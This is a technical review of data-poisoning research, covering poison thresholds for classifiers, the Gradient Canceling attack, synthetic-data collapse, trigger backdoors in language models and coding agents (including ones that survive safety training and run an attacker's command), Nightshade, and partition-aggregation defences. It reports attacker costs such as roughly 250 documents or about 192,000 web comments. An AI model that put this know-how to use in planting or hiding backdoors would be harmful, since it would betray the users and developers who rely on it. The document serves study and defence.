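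Can poison push a model to exactly the parameters an attacker wants? Training settles where the average gradient is zero, because no small change to the parameters would then reduce the loss. Write w for the parameters the attacker wants, g(μ) for the average gradient at w on the clean data, and g(ν) for the average gradient at w on the poison. The model can settle at w only if

g(μ) + ε · g(ν) = 0.

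The clean data pull the parameters away from w, so the poison has to pull equally hard toward w. With half as many poisoned examples, each one has to pull twice as hard.

The amount of poison needed depends on whether there is a limit to how much a single training example can influence the model. Least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimising squared errors, has no such limit, and an example's influence keeps growing as it moves further from the rest of the data. In theory, even a tiny amount of poison can therefore produce any line if it is extreme enough.

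Logistic regression is different. Take a poisoned example with features x and a label y of +1 or −1, and let t = y(w · x). This number is positive if the target model classifies the example correctly, and it grows with the model's confidence. The example's gradient, measured along the direction of w, is

w · g = −t / (1 + exp(t)).

To hold the weights at w against clean data that would shrink them, the poison needs this quantity to be as negative as possible. But it is positive when the model gets the example wrong, and close to zero when the model is very confident. Its lowest value is about −0.278, at t ≈ 1.28. No poisoned example can pull harder than that in this direction, however extreme its features. The required ratio is therefore

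τ = max{ w · g(μ) / 0.278, 0 }.

No poison can produce the target model if ε is below τ, but some poison can once ε is above τ, as long as the attacker is free to choose any features. Lu and colleagues can calculate τ from the target model and the clean data without training anything.

The threshold is zero when w · g(μ) is negative. In that case, larger weights than the target's would fit the clean data better, and even a tiny amount of sufficiently extreme poison can hold the model at w.

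### An example with three points

Lu and colleagues illustrate the threshold with three clean points on a line, at −1, 0 and 1. The outer two are labeled "plus" and the middle one "minus". The best logistic regression model ignores position and gives every point a two-thirds chance of being a plus, since two of the three are pluses.

Suppose the attacker wants to double the model's weights, which raises that probability from 2/3 to 4/5. For this target model, w · x is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386, at every point. Each plus contributes −1.386 × 1/5 = −0.277 to the sum of w · g, and the minus contributes 1.386 × 4/5 = 1.109. The average over the three points is

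w · g(μ) = (1.109 − 0.277 − 0.277) / 3 = 0.185,

and therefore τ = 0.185 / 0.278, or about 0.66. For three clean points, that means 1.99 poisoned ones.

Two poisoned points are just enough. If the attacker adds another plus at −1 and another at 1, the training set has four pluses and one minus, and the best model gives every point a 4/5 chance of being a plus.

This is harder if the poison has to look realistic. If the example is scaled up to 200 clean pluses and 100 clean minuses, an attacker who adds only pluses needs 200 of them to reach a ratio of four to one. If 10% of the poison must be minuses, the attacker needs twice as many points, 360 pluses and 40 minuses, which bring the totals to 560 and 140. If 20% must be minuses, no amount of poison is enough, because the poison itself has only four pluses for every minus and the clean data always bring the overall ratio below that.

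The same reasoning applies to any model. A stealth rule only restricts the attacker's choices, so it can raise the amount of poison required but never lower it. If the poison has to match the clean data exactly, g(ν) equals g(μ), and the two cannot cancel unless the clean data already produce the target model. A GAN's discriminator pushes the poison toward matching the clean data, so an attacker who uses one should expect to need more than τ.

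However, τ measures how much poison it takes to reach particular parameters, and an attacker may not need those parameters to cause errors. In the example, the clean model and the target model both classify every point as a plus. Doubling the weights makes the model more confident but changes none of its answers, so it would not help an attacker who only wants to cause mistakes. Lu and colleagues found the same effect on MNIST, where halving the weights of a damaged logistic regression model lowered τ from 1.15 to 0.54 without changing its accuracy.

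### Cancelling the clean gradient

Lu and colleagues turned the condition into an attack called Gradient Canceling. The attacker first creates a damaged target model by editing the parameters of a clean one. They then take randomly selected genuine images, keep the labels, and adjust the pixels until g(μ) + ε · g(ν) is as close to zero as possible. The target stays fixed, so the attacker does not have to retrain the victim's model at each step. The method does not use a GAN or any other generator.

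The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. ResNet-34 is a deeper relative of ResNet-18.

| Model | ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% | ε = τ | Target model itself | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 | 20.03 | 2.48 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 | 24.78 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 | 21.69 | 1.29 |
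| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 | 24.77 | 1.08 |

At 3% poison, Gradient Canceling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy more than twice as much as the autoencoder attack did. The earlier attacks were therefore far from optimal, and the small drops they caused were not evidence of a natural limit on how much poisoning can lower accuracy.

Matching the target models fully took poison-to-clean ratios between about 1 and 2.5, so poison made up 50% to 71% of the training data. Few attackers could supply that much. But at a ratio of only 3%, ResNet-18 had already lost almost two-thirds as much accuracy as its target model, so an attacker can do serious harm at ratios far below τ.

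The values of τ in the table are also estimates for these networks, not proven minimums. Lu and colleagues calculated them with the two-class formula because it predicted the results better. The minimum they proved is about a quarter of the table's value for ten classes and about one-eleventh for TinyImageNet. Exceeding the threshold also does not guarantee that an attack on a neural network will succeed.

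The 13.73-point drop exceeds the 5.8-point limit based on total variation distance for this poison share. That limit does not hold for real training, where unusual examples can have influence out of proportion to their number.

Choosing a better target increased the damage further. With the halved weights, 3% poison lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 44 points instead of 23, and the convolutional network's by 12 instead of 9.6. Greater damage may be possible, since nobody has shown that the targets were the most harmful available.

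In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) report greater damage in a worst-case setting. They start from a malicious gradient and reconstruct data points that would produce it. Poisoning as little as 1% of the data this way reduced a neural network's accuracy to the level of random guessing. They do not describe the poison as GAN-made.

### What realistic pixels and Sever take away

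The strongest Gradient Canceling results come from images whose pixel values can fall outside the range of the clean data. A defender could reject such images with a simple check, so Lu and colleagues also tested a version that clips every value to the clean range. They then applied Sever, the filter for outliers among the examples' gradients. The table shows the accuracy lost on MNIST, again in percentage points, at a ratio of 3%.

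| Model | Unclipped | Unclipped, with Sever | Clipped | Clipped, with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Fully connected network | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |

Clipping the poisoned images to valid pixel values reduced the damage by 39% to 51%. This is a mild restriction, because an image can have valid pixel values and still look nothing like a digit. A discriminator would be a stricter one and might reduce the damage further, but Lu and colleagues did not combine Gradient Canceling with a discriminator. They also report the effect of clipping only for MNIST, so the 13.73-point drop in ResNet-18's accuracy may be larger than valid images could cause.

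Sever helped less when the attacker clipped the images. It restored 9.98 points of logistic regression's accuracy without clipping but only 1.62 with it, probably because clipping had already removed the most extreme examples. The filter was also less useful against more poison. At a ratio of 10%, the unclipped attack lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 59.79 points with Sever and 63.83 without it.

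In these tests, Sever deleted as many examples as the attacker had added. A real defender would not know that number, and would risk deleting too few poisoned examples or too many clean ones.

Even with clipping and Sever, Gradient Canceling did more damage than the autoencoder attack did with no filter. Sever also reduced the damage from the autoencoder attack, from 2.79 to 2.13 points for logistic regression and from 1.11 to 0.98 for the convolutional network. Most of the damage remained, although Lu and colleagues described the reduction as significant in 2022.

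### Does a tenth of the poison do a tenth of the harm?

Few attackers could supply 3% of the text used to train a large language model, so it matters how quickly the harm shrinks as the amount of poison falls. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied this question in theory and in experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. They measure poison by its share of the training data, λ.

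In a smooth model, the harm grows with the square of the poison's share of the training data, so a tenth as much poison does a hundredth of the harm. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, which training sets to the average of the data. If the clean data averages 0 and the poison averages 10, a poison share of λ moves the parameter to 10λ. If the extra error on clean data is the square of the parameter's distance from 0, then 1% poison moves the parameter to 0.1 and adds an error of 0.01, while 0.1% poison moves it to 0.01 and adds an error of 0.0001.

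The same happens with many parameters because the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small step away from it costs very little. Halder and colleagues prove that

harm ≈ ½ λ² · (d · G d),

where d is how far the parameters move per unit of poison, and G describes how sharply the clean loss curves upwards. The result requires a smooth loss and a model that has reached a well-defined optimum. If training stops before then, a small step may change the clean loss directly, and the harm can include a part proportional to λ.

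Halder and colleagues' language models did not follow the square law. They trained models with about 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text, each with a matching clean model for comparison. They then measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly followed

perplexity with poison / perplexity without poison − 1 ≈ C · λᵃ,

where the exponent a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training. In the smaller models, a started near 1 and fell as training continued. In the larger ones, it also started near 1 but rose.

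The exponent a greatly affects how much harm a small amount of poison does. Cutting the poison to a tenth leaves about 3% of the harm if a is 1.5, 10% if a is 1, and 32% if a is 0.5. A defender who assumed the square law would expect only 1% to remain.

None of this poison came from a GAN. Halder and colleagues inserted short chat exchanges in which the user's message contained one unusual character repeated ten times. The reply was random gibberish in one version and a French translation of the beginning of an English document in the other. The repeated character makes the poison easy to recognise, so a model might learn to treat it separately from ordinary text. Poison without such a marker could have a different effect.

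Their explanation for the exponent involves rare examples that carry a lot of information. Suppose a training method limits the influence of any one example to a cap, c. A higher cap preserves more of the information in rare clean examples, but it also gives the poison more influence. Let the error from lost information shrink as 1/cᵝ and the error from poison grow as λcᵞ, where β and γ are positive constants. The two errors balance when

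c = λ^(−1/(β + γ)).

Each error is then proportional to λ^(β/(β + γ)). The harm depends on the square of the error, so the exponent on λ becomes 2β/(β + γ), which is always less than 2. If β and γ are both 1, for example, the harm is proportional to the poison share.

Halder and colleagues solved a simplified regression model exactly and found that the exponent also depends on the number of training examples per parameter. In one case, it was 1 when data were plentiful and 0.5 when the numbers of parameters and examples were comparable. With plentiful data, every parameter receives a little poison, diluted by many clean examples. When data are scarce, most parameters receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can badly distort a parameter that has few clean ones. In that case, reducing the poison reduces the number of distorted parameters, but not how distorted each one is.

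Computer simulations agreed with these predictions for the simplified model. For language models, Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts like the cap, because training stops before the model has learned some of the rarer patterns. They consider this explanation plausible but dependent on untested assumptions, and they warn that the observed law may not hold for very small poison shares.

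### What synthetic data do without an attacker

Generated poison could do some of its harm just because it is synthetic. Generative models can get worse when they learn from their own output or that of earlier models, a decline researchers call model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes an early stage, in which a model loses rare kinds of data, from a late stage, in which its output becomes narrow and repetitive.

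The decline can be severe if each model learns only from the previous one's output. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), a study of medical data, four generations of training on purely synthetic data raised perplexity on real clinical notes 39-fold. Mixing in real data reduced the damage, and adding more reduced it further.

A single round of training on mixed data is closer to a poisoning attack, and it is usually much less harmful. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on mixtures containing up to 50% synthetic data. Performance fell by 8–15% once the synthetic share exceeded 30%, and mathematical reasoning and code generation were the most sensitive. Larger models tolerated about twice as much synthetic data as smaller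 ones for the same loss of performance.

The type of synthetic data can matter more than the amount. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no sign of decline in language models trained on existing text that another model had rephrased. Newly generated textbook-style text led to noticeably higher loss, especially when the training set was small. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), small language models that first trained on high-quality synthetic text did better than models trained on the same amount of real text alone. Starting with low-quality synthetic text made the models worse, even after further training on real text.

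Some researchers have reported problems at much lower shares. *Context Collapse* cites a theoretical result that 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data, though this does not mean that 0.1% would ruin a model that already works. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* cites an experiment in which 1% caused collapse in a language model with 124 million parameters, but notes a wide gap between such warnings and developers' progress with synthetic data.

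These figures are for text, so they cannot show how much ordinary GAN images would harm a classifier. A 2022 test by Lu and colleagues offers a rough comparison. They trained their generator against a victim model that never updated, then added the resulting images to MNIST at a rate of 3%. This lowered accuracy by 0.05 points for logistic regression and 0.02 for the fully connected network, compared with 2.79 and 1.50 for the full attack. Almost all of the damage therefore seems to have come from how the attacker optimised the images rather than from their being synthetic. An equivalent test for pGAN would add the same number of images from an ordinary GAN, trained without any reward for harm.

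## How much poison does it take to plant one specific error?

About 250 poisoned documents have been enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes, though more complicated backdoors have needed more. The amount of poison needed to change what a model learns about an ordinary subject seems to be proportional to the amount of training data on that subject. A narrow attack still usually needs much less poison than one meant to lower overall accuracy.

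### Why a narrow goal is cheaper

Poison aimed at one behaviour competes mainly with the clean examples that bear on that behaviour. Suppose a training set contains k clean examples of some kind of input, and the attacker adds m examples of the same kind with a different answer. If a model could treat this kind of input separately from all others, training would lead it to give the attacker's answer the probability

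m / (m + k).

The formula does not include the size of the rest of the dataset. If a dataset of one million captioned pictures has 1,000 pictures of dogs, an attacker can bring the probability to one half by adding 1,000 pictures of cats captioned "dog", or about 0.1% of the data. If the dataset grows tenfold with the same mix, the attacker needs 10,000 pictures, still about 0.1%.

If the attacker invents a trigger phrase, no clean examples contain it, so k is zero and the formula gives the attacker's answer a probability of 100% however much clean data there is. As the dataset grows, the number of poisoned examples can stay the same, even as their share of the data approaches zero.

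Real networks use the same parameters for all inputs, so they can't keep different inputs fully separate. The poison has to appear often enough in training for the model to learn an exception to its usual behaviour, and clean training on other inputs can weaken that exception. The formula still helps to explain earlier results. pGAN's 400 poisoned images had to compete with roughly 2,000 genuine 3s and 5s to make a classifier confuse the two digits, while guided diffusion needed only 50 images among 50,000 to get one chosen picture misclassified most of the time.

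### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same as models grow. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each poisoned document paired a trigger phrase with random text, to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the phrase.

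Researchers put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. In the largest run, the poison share was therefore

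λ = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%,

or about one token in 620,000. For the model with 600 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%.

The experiments tested only three amounts of poison, so "near-constant" is a rough description. The minimum is between 100 and 250 documents, and the results would look the same if it were 110 for one model and 240 for another.

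A second backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, whatever the total amount of poison.

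### How constant is the count in fine-tuning?

Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. They fitted a formula to the success rate, with n for the total number of training examples and m for the number of poisoned ones:

success ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^m).

The number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate then grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises that number by only three or four. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same results about as well, so this one is unreliable for much larger datasets.

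The number of poisoned examples needed depends more on how the victim trains the model. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, to a sixteenth of its original value. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's settings can't know the exact number in advance.

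### What the 250-document result leaves out

Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn, and easy to measure before the model can follow instructions. Souly and colleagues left open whether a more complex behaviour would need more documents. Their largest model was also small by commercial standards.

They wanted the finished model to behave normally without the trigger, but did not require the poisoned documents to look normal. A perplexity filter would probably flag pages of random text. The result therefore gives the number of documents that must reach training, which may be fewer than an attacker must publish.

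Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many documents get through. They considered an attacker who leaves text in the comment sections of web pages, and put the chance that one attempt reaches the final training set at 0.13%. With n for the number of documents needed and p for that chance, the attacker has to make

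attempts = n / p = 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 192,000.

Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million pages, which allows for a lower chance than they measured. They consider this feasible with automated commenting.

The backdoors also faded with further clean training. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model to answer in English even when a question was in German, and the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. But this training worked directly against the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor could do that only by chance.

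### A backdoor that lasts through later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues from Anthropic, the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour and keep it in place. They wanted a coding agent to run an attacker's command on the user's computer when a trigger appeared. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison, then turned each model into an agent using only clean data.

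The table gives the results for a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request. In the second column, a request counts as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

| Parameters | Any of 32 attempts | Range over three training runs | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

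Hu and colleagues prefer the more generous measure because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. But if every attempt on the middle-sized model had an independent 10.9% chance of success, more than 97% of requests would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries. Only 52% did, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain requests and training runs.

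Larger models were more vulnerable in these tests. All three sizes learned from the same amount of text, with the same number and share of poisoned documents, so the trend concerns model size alone. Hu and colleagues expect it to continue in much larger models but have not trained any.

Later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model, its success rate was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Before any of this training, the rate was only 30%, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The poisoned agents almost never produced the command on ordinary requests, and they did about as well as clean agents on ability tests.

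The amount of poison explains only part of the success. At the same 0.1% share, writing the poisoned documents differently lowered the success rate from 92.7% of requests to 3.2%. A rare trigger that an attacker has to insert into the agent's input succeeded on 10.5%.

### Does the constant count hold for harder behaviours?

At 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, the poison amounts to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues therefore also tried smaller amounts, with one training run for each. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five combinations of model size and trigger they tested.

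That does not quite contradict the earlier result, because their documents were much shorter. Each had about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues had used. A run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a closer match. The largest model in that run produced the attacker's command on 1.4% of requests containing the rare trigger, so the backdoor had survived but was very weak.

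Three other runs are a more direct test of whether a fixed count gives a fixed result. Each model received 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare trigger, along with an amount of clean text suited to its size:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison share | Success in any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
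| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The success rate varied widely but did not follow the poison share. Repeated runs at the 0.1% share had also varied a lot, so chance could explain much of the difference. Nobody has yet established how the amount of poison needed for this kind of backdoor changes with scale.

There is better evidence from fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action alongside the one the user asked for. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, and counted a backdoor as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time.

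No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when the training set was so small that 750 would have been nearly half of it. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. The success rate showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the training set, which supports the idea that the count matters. The threshold is well above the 50 to 90 examples that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages, so the number needed seems to depend on the behaviour, though the models and training methods also differed.

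Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data by only a factor of four, from 795 to 3,181 examples, while Souly and colleagues had varied it by a factor of 100 in fine-tuning. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

In these runs, clean data instead kept the backdoor hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed at or below 2%. An attacker who adds too much poison therefore risks exposing the backdoor.

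### A fainter trigger takes more poison

The studies of language models kept the trigger fixed and changed the amount of poison. In images, an attacker can also make the trigger fainter. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) works out the trade-off for a very simple model that separates two classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength s to some examples of one class and labels them as the other.

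If the model works with fixed features, the attack's success depends on λs², where λ is the poison share and s is the trigger's strength. If the model can learn new features, as neural networks do, success depends on λs⁴ when λ is small. To get the same effect with a hundredth of the poison, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong if the features are fixed, but only about 3.2 times as strong if the model learns them. In tests on handwritten digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, attacks on networks that learned features worked with a weaker trigger at every poison share.

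By the same formula, hiding the trigger by weakening it takes much more poison. Halving its strength takes 16 times as much in a model that learns features and four times as much in one that does not.

Seddik and Seddik present their theory as consistent with a near-constant number of poisoned examples, but the match is not exact. If the clean data grow 20-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, λ falls to a twentieth of its value, and the trigger has to be about 2.1 times as strong. This may make no practical difference for a distinctive text trigger, but it is more likely to matter for a faint pattern in an image.

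### Nightshade and the meaning of one word

An attacker can also change how a model responds to an ordinary word, without a trigger. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on text-to-image models. A model trained on the poison might draw a cat when asked for a dog. Artists use the resulting tool to protect their work.

These models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small share of them show any one subject. Shan and colleagues counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public set of 600 million pictures. More than 92% of the nouns appeared in the captions of less than 0.04% of the pictures. "Dragon" appeared in 0.049% of the captions, and even "dog" appeared in only about 0.1%.

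The first test used plainly mislabelled pictures, such as cats captioned as dogs. One model had been trained on a million pictures, including an average of 2,260 related to each target subject. Adding 500 mislabelled pictures made it draw the wrong thing 77% of the time, and adding 1,000 raised this to 92%, as judged by an automatic classifier. To reach 92%, the attack needed 44% as many mislabelled pictures as there were clean pictures related to the subject.

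Nightshade increases the effect of each poisoned picture on training. It slightly alters a genuine, correctly captioned photograph of a dog so that a model's internal features for it resemble those for a cat. Shafahi and colleagues' poisoned dog pictures relied on the same idea. The altered pictures also all push the model towards the same typical cat, whereas genuine photographs of dogs vary and partly cancel out one another's influence.

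With 50 such pictures, the attack succeeded 70–80% of the time, and about 100 were enough to redirect a prompt reliably. Nightshade uses a diffusion model, not a GAN, to generate the typical cats, and the attacker then adjusts each photograph directly.

However, when Shan and colleagues added more clean pictures of a subject, the number of poisoned pictures needed for 90% success rose in proportion. It averaged about 2% of the number of clean pictures, or one poisoned picture for every 50 clean ones.

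Three of the four models that Shan and colleagues attacked are apparent exceptions to this rule. About 100 poisoned pictures changed their output, even though they had already been trained on an average of 986,000 pictures related to each subject. The likely reason is that the researchers added the poison in a later round of training on only 100,000 pictures, where a word as common as "dog" would appear about 100 times. The poison therefore had to outweigh those recent pictures more than the earlier ones.

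Narrow attacks can also add up to degrade a model's overall quality. After 250 attacks on different prompts, one model could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything.

### LightShed and the question of real damage

Nightshade's changes are hard for a person to see, but a program can be trained to find them. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that, according to the University of Cambridge, identified Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and removed the poison from them.

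LightShed learns from public examples what pattern the poison usually adds to a picture. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it then suppresses the picture's content, estimates the added pattern and subtracts it. A company could then train on the cleaned picture instead of discarding it. Because LightShed needs examples of the poison, its accuracy on Nightshade does not show how well it would work against an unpublished tool.

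No one appears to have published measurements showing that Nightshade has harmed a commercial image generator. Shan and colleagues tested one model of their own and copies of three public ones, and they controlled how much poison entered the training data. To work outside the laboratory, the poisoned pictures would have to target the same subject and teach the model to replace it with the same wrong one. They would also have to get past the company's filters and make up a large enough share of recent pictures of that subject.

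### When does the count matter, and when the share?

The results fit together fairly well if the deciding factor is how much clean data contradicts the poison:

| Study and goal | Clean data that compete | What the required poison seems to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish after a trigger | Almost none | A count, between 100 and 250 documents |
| Pallakonda and colleagues: harmful action after a trigger | Similar requests without the trigger | A count, about 750 to 1,000 examples |
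| Hu and colleagues: harmful command after a trigger | Similar requests without the trigger | Unclear |
| Shan and colleagues: a new meaning for one word | Pictures of that subject | A share, about 2% of those pictures |
| Halder and colleagues: worse language overall | The whole dataset | A share of the whole dataset |

An attacker most plausibly needs a fixed number of poisoned examples when the trigger is absent from clean data. If clean examples of the same input keep arriving as the dataset grows, the poison more likely has to make up a fixed share of the data. Halder and colleagues used larger poison shares than backdoor studies do because they were measuring overall quality, which every clean document helps to maintain.

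Draganov and colleagues' attack had a narrow goal, to plant a hidden preference about a single subject, but its success still depended on the share of the training data that was poisoned. Their standard attack had no trigger to set the poisoned answers apart, so clean answers to the same kinds of request could counteract it.

This division is an inference from separate experiments, and some cases fall between the two. A rare disease or an obscure place name, for example, may appear in only a few dozen clean documents. An attacker could outnumber those with a small fixed set of documents until more people wrote about the subject.

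### What nobody has measured for GAN-made poison

None of this poison came from a GAN, and no comparable test of GAN-made poison varies dataset size, model size and stealth together. Muñoz-González and colleagues varied dataset size only in their tests of overall error, and tried pGAN's 3-to-5 attack at a single size.

pGAN's attack would probably need a fixed share, because a larger set of digits contains more genuine 3s and 5s to contradict the poison. A GAN-made backdoor, such as Turner and colleagues' blended images, might need a more nearly constant count, since its trigger does not occur in clean pictures. Nobody has tested either prediction.

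To test them, researchers would have to train generators at several settings of the detectability weight, add their output to datasets of very different sizes, and train both small and large networks on the result. They would also have to record how many poisoned images pass a filter, because stealthier images can reduce the number an attacker has to submit even if each one is weaker. Suppose an attack with crude poison needs 250 images to pass the filter and 1% of submitted images do, so the attacker has to submit 25,000. If a GAN's images are half as potent but 3% pass, the attacker needs 500 to pass and has to submit only about 16,700.

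## What protects a model when the poison cannot be filtered out?

A defender who cannot recognise the poison can still limit how much any one training example affects the model. The strongest guarantee comes from training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote, but this lowers accuracy, and the guarantee holds only for small amounts of poison. If the attack causes one kind of mistake, counting the finished model's errors in each class takes less work and is more likely to expose the attack.

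### One example, one vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into k parts with a fixed rule. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide the sum by k, and use the remainder as the part number. The rule depends only on the example, so adding or removing one example never moves another to a different part. They then train one model on each part, with the random settings fixed so that the same data always produce the same model. Every model votes on the class of a new image, and the image is assigned the class with the most votes.

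An added example affects one part, one model, and at most one vote. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning class and n₂ the number for the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the number of added examples is no more than

r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one.

Suppose 1,200 models give 800 votes to one digit, 300 to another, and 100 to the rest. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After 249 such examples, the winner still leads by 551 to 549, and the 250th produces a tie. Altering an existing example counts as a removal and an addition, because the new version may fall into a different part. The same votes therefore protect against only 124 altered examples.

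The defender does not need clean data to use this guarantee. If the vote is 800 to 300 on a dataset with at most 249 added examples, the answer would have been the same without them. A realistic fake can change no more votes than an image of random noise can, so a GAN's discriminator does not help the attacker exceed that limit.

A variant for flipped labels gives much stronger guarantees, but it does not cover GAN-made images because it assumes that the attacker changes only the labels. Each model learns from all the images but uses only the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 parts, the variant tolerated 392 flipped labels for half of the test images and was still 89% accurate.

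Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, improved this kind of guarantee by calculating how many label flips each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one flip always changes its vote. With this calculation, an ensemble trained on 10 parts of CIFAR-10 tolerated up to 26.5% more flips than one trained on 1,000 parts without it. Their main results are for neural networks of infinite width, a mathematical idealisation, and again cover only changes to labels.

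### What the vote costs

When the data is split into 1,200 parts, each model learns from only about 50 MNIST images. In Levine and Feizi's tests, the individual models were right 77% of the time on average, but their combined vote was right 96% of the time. Splitting the data reduced accuracy much more for photographs. The last column shows how many examples an attacker could add or remove while the method still guaranteed a correct answer for half of the test images.

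| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Many published attacks use more poison than these guarantees cover. The 448 changes on MNIST are about 0.75% of the training set, whereas pGAN's attack on 3s and 5s used 4% poison, which would be 2,400 images in a set of that size. On CIFAR-10, the limit of nine is well below the 50 images that guided diffusion used to get one chosen picture misclassified most of the time. The vote may still help beyond these limits, but it is not guaranteed to.

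Lu and colleagues tested the method in their 2023 study of Gradient Canceling. Splitting the training data into 1,200 parts lowered their convolutional network's accuracy on clean MNIST from 99.13% to 95.53%, and using 3,000 parts lowered it to 93.15%. At a poison ratio of 0.8%, the attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy by 2.77 percentage points and that of the vote among 1,200 models by 1.66 points. But the undefended network was still about 96.4% accurate after the attack, better than the vote had been before it, so a defender who cared only about overall accuracy would have done better without the defence. Voting makes more sense for protecting individual answers, and here it guaranteed 47% of them.

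### Larger datasets and language models

Aggregation defenses sharply reduce accuracy on large image collections with many classes. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5% for a single model to 35.9% when the training data was split into three parts and 18.3% when it was split into sixteen. Even a unanimous vote of sixteen models guarantees an answer against at most eight added examples.

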